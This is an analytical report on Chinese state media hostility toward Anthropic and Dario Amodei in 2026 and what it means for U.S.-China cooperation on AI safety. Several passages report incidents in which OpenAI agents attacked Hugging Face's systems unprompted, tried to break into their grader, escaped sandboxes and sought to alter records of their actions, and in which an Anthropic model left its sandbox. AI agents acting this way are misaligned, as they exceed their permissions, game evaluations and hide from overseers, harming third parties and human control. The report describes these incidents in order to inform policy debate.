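# Chinese state media's hostility toward American AI laboratories and its effect on U.S.-China cooperation on AI safety

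## Who speaks for Beijing, and what cooperation on AI safety means

Chinese state media are the newspapers, news agencies and broadcasters that the Chinese state or the Communist Party owns or directs. In 2026 some of them began attacking the American companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Their main target is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom they accuse of using talk of safety to hold China back. The two governments still have reasons to work together on the risks Amodei writes about, including loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Informed people disagree about whether the attacks make cooperation harder, and the answer depends a good deal on who wrote them.

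In mid-September 2026 the editors of Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, called Amodei's essay in favour of slowing frontier AI a "Cold War playbook" against China, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. About a week later Chinese and American officials held their first talks on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman confirmed in the same paper's *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks are hard to explain if the editorial gave Beijing's position, so it helps to know first who owns the paper and how freely its editors write.

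### The outlets and their owners

All the large news organisations in mainland China ultimately answer to the Communist Party. State Media Monitor's *China*, a profile by a research project that tracks state control of the press, covers 17 active outlets and identifies none with an independent board, a charter that protects its editors or an outside overseer. A 2018 reform moved supervision of news publishing into the Party's Central Publicity Department. The five outlets most relevant to this report differ mainly in their readers and in how much freedom their editors have.

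People's Daily is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee and answers directly to it. Officials across the country read its editorials as statements of the Party's position, according to State Media Monitor's *People's Daily* (2025). Writing groups at the paper also publish commentary under standing pen names, from which practised readers can judge how authoritative a text is. The important pen name in foreign affairs is Zhong Sheng, which sounds like the Chinese for "voice of China". When a Zhong Sheng article attacked the United States in May 2019, Xinhua republished it prominently and a CCTV newsreader read long extracts on the main evening news, as The China Project reported in *People's Daily attacks 'arrogant' America, dials up rhetoric* (2019).

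Xinhua, the national news agency, belongs to the State Council, China's cabinet. It supplies news in 15 languages to more than 8,200 foreign and Chinese news organisations. One of its departments also writes reference reports for officials. Under rules that go back to 1950, the central government releases its announcements through Xinhua, and Xinhua's wording prevails wherever another outlet's differs. State Media Monitor's *Xinhua* (2026) also quotes a reminder to employees in the agency's budget document that they are Party people before they are Xinhua people.

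CCTV, the national television broadcaster, has been part of China Media Group since 2018. The group broadcasts in China and abroad in dozens of languages. The Publicity Department supervises the group, and the group's president is also a deputy head of the department, according to State Media Monitor's *China Media Group*.

China Daily has published in English since 1981 to present China's positions to foreigners. It too comes under the Central Committee, and the Publicity Department manages it. State Media Monitor's *China Daily* (2026) recounts how the Foreign Ministry disowned one of the paper's videos. In July 2026 the paper posted an AI-generated video that showed Filipinos as monkeys. After Manila demanded its removal, a ministry spokesman said the video was not an act of the government. The disavowal was easy to make and may have been merely convenient, but it shows that the ministry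 will not take responsibility for everything a Party newspaper publishes.

Global Times, which started in 1993 under People's Daily, has to earn its own money. Clyde Yicheng Wang, who studies Chinese propaganda at Washington and Lee University, describes the arrangement in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"*. The propaganda authorities set the general direction of the reporting, and People's Daily can order an article on a given subject. Within those limits, the editors try to attract readers, and they have found that belligerent articles attract more of them.

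Publicity officials control all these newsrooms partly through daily messages. They used to send faxes, but now they text newsroom leaders, telling them not to "hype" a given subject, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). On major subjects that affect people's livelihoods, local outlets follow the lead of Xinhua, People's Daily and CCTV.

Chinese and English editions have different readers and, at least at Global Times, partly different staff. In 2016 the English edition had its own office and about twenty foreign editors, who handled everything except politics, according to Quartz reporting collected by China Digital Times in *Who Does Global Times Speak For?* (2016). One former foreign editor said the opinion pieces were the point of the paper, so reporters on the other pages could cover labour protests or gay rights. In FPRI's *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding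 National Security Policy* (2011), the witness noted that the language barrier keeps many Chinese from reading foreign news, and advised analysts to ask what the authorities want whenever the messages at home and abroad diverge. An English editorial about Anthropic reaches American reporters, investors and officials, but the Chinese officials who would have to carry out an AI agreement learn their government's position from other documents.

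A sharp post from a People's Daily social media account deserves less weight than the same sentence in the newspaper. An employee of one official outlet told Wang that the restrictions on the printed paper stand at 9 or 10 and those on its social media accounts at 4 or 5. Managers also judge the social media teams by traffic.

### Ranking the voices

Specialists in Chinese politics rank official words by the office behind them. The table runs from the most authoritative voice to the least.

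| Voice | Whose position it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statements and readouts (a readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting) | The leadership's | China's account of a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump |
| Ministries and their spokespeople | The government's, on matters in the ministry's charge | The commerce ministry's confirmation of the AI talks |
| People's Daily editorials and commentary | The Party's, to a degree that depends on the signature | The Zhong Sheng article of May 2019 |
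| Tabloid editorials | The editors', within limits that propaganda officials set | The Global Times editorial on Amodei's essay |
| Experts whom reporters quote | Their own, after an editor has chosen them | A technology commentator in a Global Times news report |

Authority also varies within these rows. A statement in the name of the Chinese government outranks one in the name of the Foreign Ministry, and both outrank a spokesperson's answer at a press briefing. At People's Daily, a formal editorial outranks an article signed "commentator", and most of what the paper prints is ordinary reporting that commits no one to a position. Xinhua's wording is official when it transmits a leader's words or a text it marks as authorised, but opinions differ on its own commentaries. Strict readers discount them, while a reporter at a large state outlet told the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank,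 that editorials in both Xinhua and People's Daily more or less give the government's position.

Republication can make an article look more authoritative than it is. On 14 September 2026 the People's Daily website carried a long news report against Amodei, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026), but credited it to Global Times, a lower-ranking paper. The report therefore does not have the standing of a People's Daily commentary. Headlines can also obscure a source's rank. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributed a comment on the essay to China's commerce ministry. If the ministry did comment, its words matter more than the editorial, because the ministry takes part in the trade consultations where the AI talks took place.

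A provocative item in Global Times can reveal little about policy. In April 2016, the paper's website ran a poll asking whether China should take Taiwan by force within three to five years. China's internet regulator reprimanded the paper over the poll, which a foreign analyst could easily have read as a hint of official planning. The regulator also faulted the paper's coverage of other subjects, from North Korea to Donald Trump, and gave it a month to make corrections. Hu Xijin, the editor at the time, confirmed the reprimand to Quartz and called such things normal. In an interview excerpted by China Digital Times, he said that officials often privately share the views he prints, and that there is sometimes "a big gap between an idea and a policy".

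Other reporting also suggests that the Global Times does not always speak for Beijing. In 2018, The Economist wrote in *China's Global Times plays a peculiar role* that the paper had ignored orders to play down tensions with America. After the paper published a series of attacks on South Koreans, Chinese diplomats reportedly told officials in Seoul that its editorials did not necessarily give Beijing's line, though the Lowy Institute described this only as "understood".

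All this evidence comes from Hu's tenure, which ended in December 2021. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese-language media, notes speculation at the time that the central leadership wanted firmer political guidance over the paper. If it got that, a 2026 editorial may be closer to official thinking than a 2016 one was. Wang also argues that the vagueness is deliberate, because the authorities gain from leaving foreigners to guess whether a Global Times attack signals the state's intentions. Readers can reasonably infer that propaganda officials tolerated the September editorial and perhaps wanted it, and that some people in government probably agree with it, but they can't infer from it what Chinese negotiators will accept.

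### Hostile coverage and criticism

Hostile coverage means reporting or comment that attributes bad faith or harmful aims to an American AI company or executive, whereas criticism objects to a particular act or claim. The distinction depends on what the writer alleges, however mild or rude the language.

The Global Times editorial is clearly hostile because it claims that safety is a pretext. Global Times granted that Amodei's essay might look like a rational statement about safety, but said its true agenda was to curb China's AI development, preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global AI governance. *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), a summary by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, uses the phrase "hidden agenda". Amodei stated part of that agenda openly, writing that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly",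 a passage that Global Times itself quoted in its news report. An accurate account of his wish to slow China would not have been hostile on its own.

The news report that People's Daily Online carried contains a borderline case. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the reporters that Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China while wanting to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models. Xiang also called the rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless", but his argument doesn't depend on those adjectives. It counts as criticism because an American supporter of arms control could make the same argument and Amodei could answer it. Elsewhere in the article, Xiao Qian, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, said that Amodei wants tighter restrictions to protect his company's competitive advantage.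 Her statement counts as hostile because it is a claim about his motive.

The label "hostile" describes the kind of accusation someone made, not whether it is true. A hostile accusation can be correct, since companies do have commercial motives, and it can come from an American. The same article cites the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote that Amodei was making a case for concentrating enormous power in Anthropic.

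### Distillation, export controls and open-weight models

In distillation, a developer sends a strong AI model many questions and trains a smaller model to produce similar answers. The smaller model gains some of the stronger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Distillation differs from stealing a model because the developer never needs the stronger model's weights, the internal numbers that are set during training and determine how a model behaves. American officials have accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of copying American technology through distillation. Beijing responds that the practice is common in the industry and accuses Washington of a double standard, according to ABC Color.

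U.S. export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Chinese companies' remote access to such chips. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of chips, so a country that cannot get enough of them trains fewer and smaller models. Remote access matters because a company can rent computing power in a foreign data centre without importing any chips. Stan reported that Amodei asked Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking machinery and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

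The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Global Times calls these models open-source, though that term strictly implies releasing more than the weights. Chinese companies are strong in these models, and Xiao argued that they challenge Anthropic's closed models on cost, performance and appeal to developers. The important difference for safety is that a developer cannot recall published weights once people have downloaded them, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and withdraw it if it discovers a serious problem.

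### Four levels of cooperation

Cooperation on AI safety covers activities that require very different things from the two governments. A newspaper campaign could affect an arrangement that depends on company engineers even if it has no effect on a meeting of diplomats. This section therefore separates cooperation into four levels and considers who has to trust whom at each.

Dialogue is the least demanding form of cooperation. Officials meet and describe their concerns without committing to anything more. Each delegation has to believe that the other has its leaders' authority and will not use the meeting merely for show or to collect intelligence. Only the leaders who approve the meeting and the ministries that send the delegates need to be convinced. Unofficial dialogue, in which scientists, former officials or company staff meet without negotiating for their governments, requires even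 less from leaders, but participants need some confidence that their own authorities will not punish them for going.

Warning each other of incidents is harder. One government has to tell the other, quickly and truthfully, that an AI system has caused serious harm or may be about to. The government that gives the warning exposes a weakness, so it must trust the other to respond to the danger rather than exploit the admission. Trust between leaders is not enough, because company engineers would often notice the problem first and would have to trust their own government enough to report it. The officials on duty in both capitals would then have to believe what they heard. An incident channel, a direct line for such warnings, does not guarantee that anyone will use it. The American and Chinese presidents did not use their hotline in 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with a U.S. Navy surveillance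 plane near Hainan.

Sharing testing methods involves technical staff from companies and government institutes. Some methods, such as a procedure for checking whether a model obeys an order to stop, are harmless to share. But a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a rival can learn from its results what the model can do. The testers therefore need to trust their counterparts to use the methods to find faults and to report results honestly. They also need clear permission from security and export control officials, who may regard what engineers consider a safety measure as a transfer of technology.

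Under mutual limits with verification, both governments would restrict something measurable, such as the computing power used to train a model, and let each other check. Amodei's proposal for worldwide pacing would need such an arrangement. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down, according to The Straits Times. Verification reduces the need to take a rival's word, but it still requires trust, because inspectors or monitoring equipment have to get near data centres that security services regard as strategic assets. Leaders and militaries on both sides would have to accept that exposure, as would the companies that own the machines and, in the United States, probably Congress. They would also have to trust that the limit covers what matters. A cap on training runs would leave published open-weight models in circulation, and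 a laboratory that relied on distillation could make its models more capable while staying under the cap.

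## What Chinese official outlets have said about American AI companies

Each of the main Chinese attacks of 2026 was a response to a recent action by an American company or the American government. These actions also help explain why Anthropic became the main target. Between January 2025 and September 2026, the company or its chief executive publicly asked the American government at least four times to restrict China's access to chips.

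### Before September 2026

In July 2024 OpenAI blocked developers in China from using its programming interface, which lets other companies build on its models. Anthropic's public campaign began six months later and focused on chips, after DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released a model that came close in some respects to the best American ones at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the release made restrictions on chip sales "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier, because they kept democracies ahead. But he thought many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated". He also discussed DeepSeek's willingness to generate information about biological weapons in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

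In September 2025 Anthropic closed its models to companies with majority owners based in China or another restricted region, wherever the companies themselves were located. A Chinese group could no longer buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that no other frontier AI company had gone so far. He also said that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important controllable factor in whether the Chinese Communist Party could close the gap. A few weeks before he testified, Anthropic had reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign.

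On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper describing two scenarios for 2028. In the better one, democracies have a commanding lead because policymakers tightened controls on computing power for Chinese laboratories, disrupted distillation and sped up the adoption of AI at home. In the worse one, the Chinese Communist Party is competitive near the frontier. The paper cited an analysis that put the total computing capacity of Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, at only 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

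Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published a reply two weeks later. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it advised Washington to get tougher when it could have advised dialogue. Trump and Xi had met in Beijing that same month. Most of this criticism is about what Anthropic did, and the complaint about timing is a fair one. Only the claim of anxiety concerns motive, and it is a milder accusation than bad faith.

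In June the same kind of commentary barely criticized Anthropic. The American government had demanded that the company suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Anthropic had no practical way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline everywhere. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), an opinion article in China Daily, compared the demand to Cold War tactics and blamed Washington. It described Anthropic as having taken a drastic step in response to an impractical order. At least on that page of China Daily, writers could distinguish the company from the government when the government had imposed the restriction.

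By late summer the tone was harsher. China's industry ministry warned publicly that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a serious security backdoor and could send users' location and identity markers to remote servers without their consent. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to CCTV, published a long article based on that warning on 30 August. The article acknowledged that Anthropic's models held the top three places in leading rankings and that 47 percent of American developers used Claude Code. It described the company's coming stock market listing as "the largest IPO in history" and predicted that Anthropic would sell investors a story about a market of more than $30 trillion. It contrasted this with American public opposition and intellectuals' worries about monopoly, and asked how a company so sure that it was saving humanity had come to stand for "overreach,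 surveillance, and hegemony".

Sarcasm from a social media account is weak evidence of policy. The industry ministry's warning is stronger evidence because it is an official act. Its use of "backdoor" is questionable, though, because security engineers generally use the word for a hidden way into a system, and the complaint as Yuyuan Tantian relayed it was about data being sent out. A company that refuses Chinese customers has an obvious reason to find out where its users are, which makes the data collection plausible but doesn't show whether users had agreed to it.

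### The distillation dispute

American companies and officials have accused Chinese laboratories of large-scale copying. Anthropic's account, as summarised by The Decoder, is that the laboratories open thousands of fake accounts, collect the answers of American models and use them to reproduce the models' abilities. The White House science office blamed Beijing itself for "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work*. In the second week of September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the capabilities of models such as Claude and GPT, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

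China's Commerce Ministry replied on Wednesday 9 September that the accusation of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law. It also defended distillation as a normal technical and commercial practice, and accused Washington of turning it into a political weapon and applying double standards. The two positions are compatible if the ministry was denying the scale or the illegality rather than the practice itself.

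The two governments were partly arguing about different things. Distillation is indeed common, and a developer who distils its own model, or one it has permission to use, does nothing wrong. The American complaint is about permission and deception. A laboratory that opens accounts under false names to get round a ban breaks the seller's terms, even if a court might hesitate to call it theft. The ministry didn't mention fake accounts in the remarks Global Times reproduced. But only Anthropic can inspect those accounts on its own servers, so anyone judging the scale of the copying has to rely heavily on the company and the American government.

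The ministry ended by calling the American statement "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI, monopolising computing power and suppressing competition. Stan mistakenly presented those words as the ministry's answer to Amodei's essay, but the ministry spoke on 9 September and Amodei published on the 12th. The mistake is easy to make because Global Times placed the older statement near the end of its report on the essay. The correction matters diplomatically because the ministry, which confirmed the first AI talks, was attacking the American government's accusation and said nothing in that statement about Amodei's plan to slow AI down.

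### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026) set off the September coverage with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which he feared could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control them. His second was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

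He stressed that under pacing, companies would go on training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would check that they had done so. He thought that proposals for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

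His plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to verify safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once and without conditions. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, with due attention to verification.

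He asked for both cooperation with China and restrictions on it. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he wrote that global pacing would require China's cooperation, and he described four levels of it, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level was a "speed limit" on AI systems improving themselves, modeled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between Washington and Moscow. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Falcucci also quotes him as calling the threat "militarily existential" in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*.

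Besides the restrictions on chips, chipmaking machinery and remote access, Amodei wanted a crackdown on distillation and tighter security at AI companies to prevent theft of model weights. He expected these measures, if well executed, to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, when he said AI would matter most geopolitically.

The size of the American lead connects the two halves of the plan. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the lead shrinks, so its size limits how long the Americans can go slowly. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that Amodei acknowledges this constraint. On this reasoning, chip controls allow more time for safety work. They also leave China further behind, and Amodei assured his readers that pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", so a Chinese official could accept the whole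 argument about danger and still have good reason to dislike the plan.

### The replies of 13 and 14 September

Global Times published its editorial the day after the essay. According to the Spanish-language newspaper La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU.* (2026), the editors cited three of Amodei's measures as evidence of a hidden purpose: the ban on selling chips and chipmaking machinery, action against distillation, and the protection of model weights. They also cited his remark that democracies must not be naive about China. They concluded from these that he wanted to "strangle" Chinese AI and then negotiate a slowdown from a position of strength.

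Amodei did ask for all three items on the list, and the conclusion about sequence also has some merit. He wrote that his steps need not come strictly in order, but in practice the export controls would come first, because Washington can impose them alone, while a global limit needs Beijing's agreement.

The editors wanted China inside whatever system governs AI. They warned that shutting it out would raise the cost of trial and error and the risk of losing control, presumably because laboratories that hide their failures from one another will repeat them. That argument only works if loss of control is a real danger, so the editors accepted much of Amodei's premise while rejecting his plan. In the title, they blamed America's "tech right", which is odd because a Republican president denounced the proposal within two days.

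The Global Times news report focused instead on financial motives. Its strongest source was Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at a Shenzhen institute and once worked with Amodei. Liu argued that companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. If the public comes to believe that AI will decide the future of civilisation, the company that makes it becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. Governments then give it more attention, rivals find it harder to enter the market and its valuation rises. In Liu's account, talk of a Chinese threat both serves American geopolitics and adds to the companies' value.

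This claim about incentives would be worth considering if an American economist had made it. The report's evidence for it is weaker. The reporters counted twelve mentions of China in the essay, which shows little more than that China was a theme. They also quoted Western news organisations at length, sometimes unfairly. For instance, they presented The Atlantic as raising doubts about Amodei, when the quoted sentences described how sceptics and supporters of faster AI would dismiss him.

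The article covered what Amodei wanted to do to China but left out almost all of his plans for his own industry. It quoted Hugging Face's chief executive on China's success with open-weight models without mentioning that OpenAI's agents had attacked his company, which was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. It also omitted Anthropic's agreement to let in outside evaluators.

The experts in the report still considered safety important. Xiang asked for dialogue, risk assessment and multilateral coordination, and thought a basic consensus on safety among the major AI powers would matter more as the technology advanced. Liu said long-term risks deserve serious attention and that the point of governance is to keep humans in ultimate control "regardless of who develops" the technology.

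China Daily's editorial of 14 September also attacked Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who had endorsed the essay. It called the three men's position a "coordinated play". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the three aims the editorial alleged: to blunt China's advance, to win favourable policy at home and to keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. The editorial compared the proposed coordination to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

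China Daily's evidence was mostly timing. Curbs on chips had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, and the newspaper pointed to the low cost and good performance of DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi K3. It concluded that American efforts to hold China back were moving from hardware to software. The events did happen in that order, but the order doesn't establish a motive, because the Hugging Face attack happened in the same months and could also explain why Amodei wrote when he did. Altman and Musk endorsed the essay after it appeared, but that doesn't show that the three had planned it together.

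The same China Daily editorial that accused American executives of bad faith also recommended cooperation. It argued that treating AI as a zero-sum race makes shared risks harder to manage, and that the two countries should work together "where neither can manage the consequences alone". It called the planned AI talks between the two governments and later high-level meetings "opportunities for practical engagement", as The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* also reported. The same day, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that warned of "recursive self-improvement", the process that had alarmed Amodei.

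The Foreign Ministry was the most restrained. Asked about the essay at a press briefing on 14 September, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that AI development should benefit all humanity and that all parties should promote an open and inclusive approach, according to the Turkish magazine Capital. He added that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The remarks that reporters quoted were sharply critical but didn't accuse Amodei of hidden motives. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, an opinion article in The Straits Times, Lim (2026) interprets Beijing's position as a demand for an equal role in setting standards.

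The day before, a top Chinese security official had published an essay accusing "certain nations", which KPBS took to mean the United States, of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The accusation concerned governments, so it is closer to the Commerce Ministry's statement than to the newspapers' campaign against Amodei.

Foreign commentators have sometimes misattributed statements from Chinese official outlets. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but the Global Times editors wrote it.

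### How the charges stand up

The papers are right that Amodei wants to contain China's AI industry, but he does not disguise this aim as they claim. He had been calling for chip controls for at least twenty months before he called for a slowdown. If containment were all he wanted, he could have kept asking for it without the safety argument, which made him enemies in Washington. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators also burdens the company without slowing China.

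Still, The New Indian Express points out a tension in Amodei's plan, which asks America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It also points out that he spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Readers in Beijing could reasonably notice that imbalance.

American hawks said the same proposal would help China. Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The Washington Examiner ran an opinion piece under a headline accusing people who warn of AI disaster of doing Beijing's work. These opposing accusations concerned different parts of the proposal, with Chinese critics concentrating on the chip controls and American critics on the slowdown.

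Commercial self-interest is harder to rule out. Anthropic was preparing for a listing that The New Indian Express expected to value it at more than $2 trillion, and cheap Chinese models compete for its customers. Other American companies have profited from warnings about China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter Beijing, and each won lucrative defence contracts. Companies can therefore profit in the way Liu described, though this isn't evidence about Anthropic.

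Some of Anthropic's conduct fits the charge poorly. The company gives up revenue by barring Chinese-owned customers, and it called the claims about DeepSeek overstated, which a company bent on exaggerating the competition would be unlikely to do. Still, the bar also keeps Anthropic's best models away from rivals who might learn from them, so it could serve both the company's interest and its stated principles. An American critique, ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, compares the company's views on China to religious faith, held with a confidence that the facts don't support. If so, the company is sincere but mistaken, which is a different fault from the one Global Times alleges. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, finds that analysts in Beijing tend to look for explanations in balance sheets and opinion polls and underestimate how deeply some Americans believe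 what they say.

Chinese writers use the word "monopoly" for at least two things. The Commerce Ministry meant America's hold on computing power. Anthropic's own paper helps the ministry's case, because the company cited Huawei's small share of capacity as an advantage to defend. China Daily used the image of a club to describe agreements among the companies. Amodei did propose that competitors agree to limit the rate of progress, and he wanted an antitrust waiver to make this legal. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements, because leading companies can use them to keep out newcomers. The outside evaluators might guard against that, but they would be checking for safety and would have no particular reason to look for a cartel.

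The charge of exclusion is about half right. Amodei did not propose governing AI worldwide without China, since his final step requires an agreement with it. But the democracies would write their standards first, and China would join later with less bargaining power. Liang and Hu describe Anthropic's May paper as favoring a future in which America is 12 to 24 months ahead and dominates rule-making. China Daily's remark that a framework without China "is not quite global" is a reasonable answer to that. China is also excluded from the products themselves, in Anthropic's case as a deliberate policy.

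The accusation of unsafe conduct has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence comes mainly from America. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its findings. Amodei acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These are more serious matters than the collection of users' locations. The Global Times report on the essay could have quoted American chief executives as evidence that their laboratories had lost control of their products, but it did not. An honest account of the attack would have supported Amodei's case for slowing down as well as the case against the companies.

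### Amodei, Altman, Musk and Huang

A comparison of the four men based on prominent articles like these can cover what Chinese outlets say about them, but not how often they say it. Measuring frequency would require counting everything that a fixed set of outlets published about each company over the same period, in Chinese and English, including neutral and favourable pieces.

Amodei receives by far the most personal treatment. Yuyuan Tantian contrasted his talk of a "stunningly beautiful" future with his company's reputation, and Global Times devoted a full news report to him. Zhang reports that Yicai, a state-owned business outlet, sympathetically covered a blog post in which a DeepSeek researcher likened Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The September articles contain no comparable abuse of Altman or Musk.

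Altman and Musk appear mainly as Amodei's allies. Altman had agreed with the proposal and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Musk had posted that "Dario is right". On that basis, China Daily included both men in the scheme it alleged, but the Global Times news report named neither. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also endorsed the essay within 48 hours, yet China Daily counted only three companies in the club. The attention each man receives seems to depend more on what he has asked Washington to do to China than on his views about the dangers of AI. Amodei wrote the chip proposals, and the others' brief endorsements of a slowdown gave Chinese editors much less to quote.

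Jensen Huang offers a contrast to Amodei because he runs Nvidia, which designs the chips that Amodei wants to keep out of China. In the autumn of 2026 the New York Times reported that American security services suspected that a businesswoman with whom Huang had had an affair was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's Foreign Ministry called the spying accusations "groundless" and "a smear", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security.

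The denial of the accusation against Huang and the ministry's rebuke to Amodei are weak evidence that Beijing protects its friends in the industry. The accusation was also against China, so a spokesman would have denied it whichever American was involved. Huang's presence when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September is weak evidence too, because it was up to Trump whether to bring him. The firmer difference between the two men is commercial. Nvidia gains when Washington lets it sell chips to China, and Amodei has spent two years asking Washington not to allow those sales.

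## The view that hostile coverage damages cooperation

The most capable AI models are mostly American, so American companies usually meet the dangers first. If Chinese readers have learned to hear those companies' warnings as moves against China, the people best placed to raise an alarm are the ones whom Beijing is least likely to believe. The argument that hostile coverage does harm starts from this worry and has four steps:

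1. Much of the evidence about frontier risks comes from American laboratories.
2. Hostile coverage teaches Chinese officials, engineers and the public to read these laboratories' warnings as attempts at containment.
3. People who read them that way discount the warnings, or would pay a price for acting on them.
4. Cooperation on safety therefore suffers.

The evidence for the first step is good, and it gets thinner from there.

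### Where evidence of danger comes from

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much outsiders depend on disclosure by American companies. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on a test built from real software vulnerabilities. The agents escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and none alerted a human. METR found that at least a fifth showed interest in altering the records of their actions. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had also left its sandbox and reached the internet. Outsiders could hardly have learned such details without the companies' logs.

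But Chinese readers don't have to take a company's word for all of this. METR and Redwood Research, another American safety organisation, investigated the attack independently, and both they and OpenAI published their reports in Chinese as well as English. China's dependence on American warnings may also be temporary, because a Chinese laboratory that builds a model in the class of Mythos can look for the same behaviour on its own machines. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discussed what such a Chinese model would mean.

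### What readers learn from the coverage

The best support for the second step is the long article that Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to CCTV, published on 30 August. Its author mocked Anthropic and also offered a theory of what Americans mean by safety. The author argued that Washington had labelled cheaper and more open Chinese models as threats, and that if an American company writes the definitions, its competitors will always count as unsafe. ChinaTalk concludes that Beijing sees the whole Western discussion of AI safety as captured by companies like Anthropic, and through them by Washington. Someone who accepts that theory has a reason to distrust the next safety warning before reading it.

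Distortions also get worse as other outlets repeat them. The Global Times news report quoted The Atlantic misleadingly. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), which summarises that report for English readers, attributes the sceptics' dismissal of Amodei to The Atlantic itself.

The same state media have also spread the evidence of danger, which weakens this step. On 29 August, the day before the Yuyuan Tantian article, the science ministry's newspaper ran a prominent and neutral account of the Hugging Face attack. The account drew on both investigations and repeated OpenAI's description of the attack as a warning to the world. In a separate piece, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry told the paper that companies should treat every AI agent as a potential insider threat.

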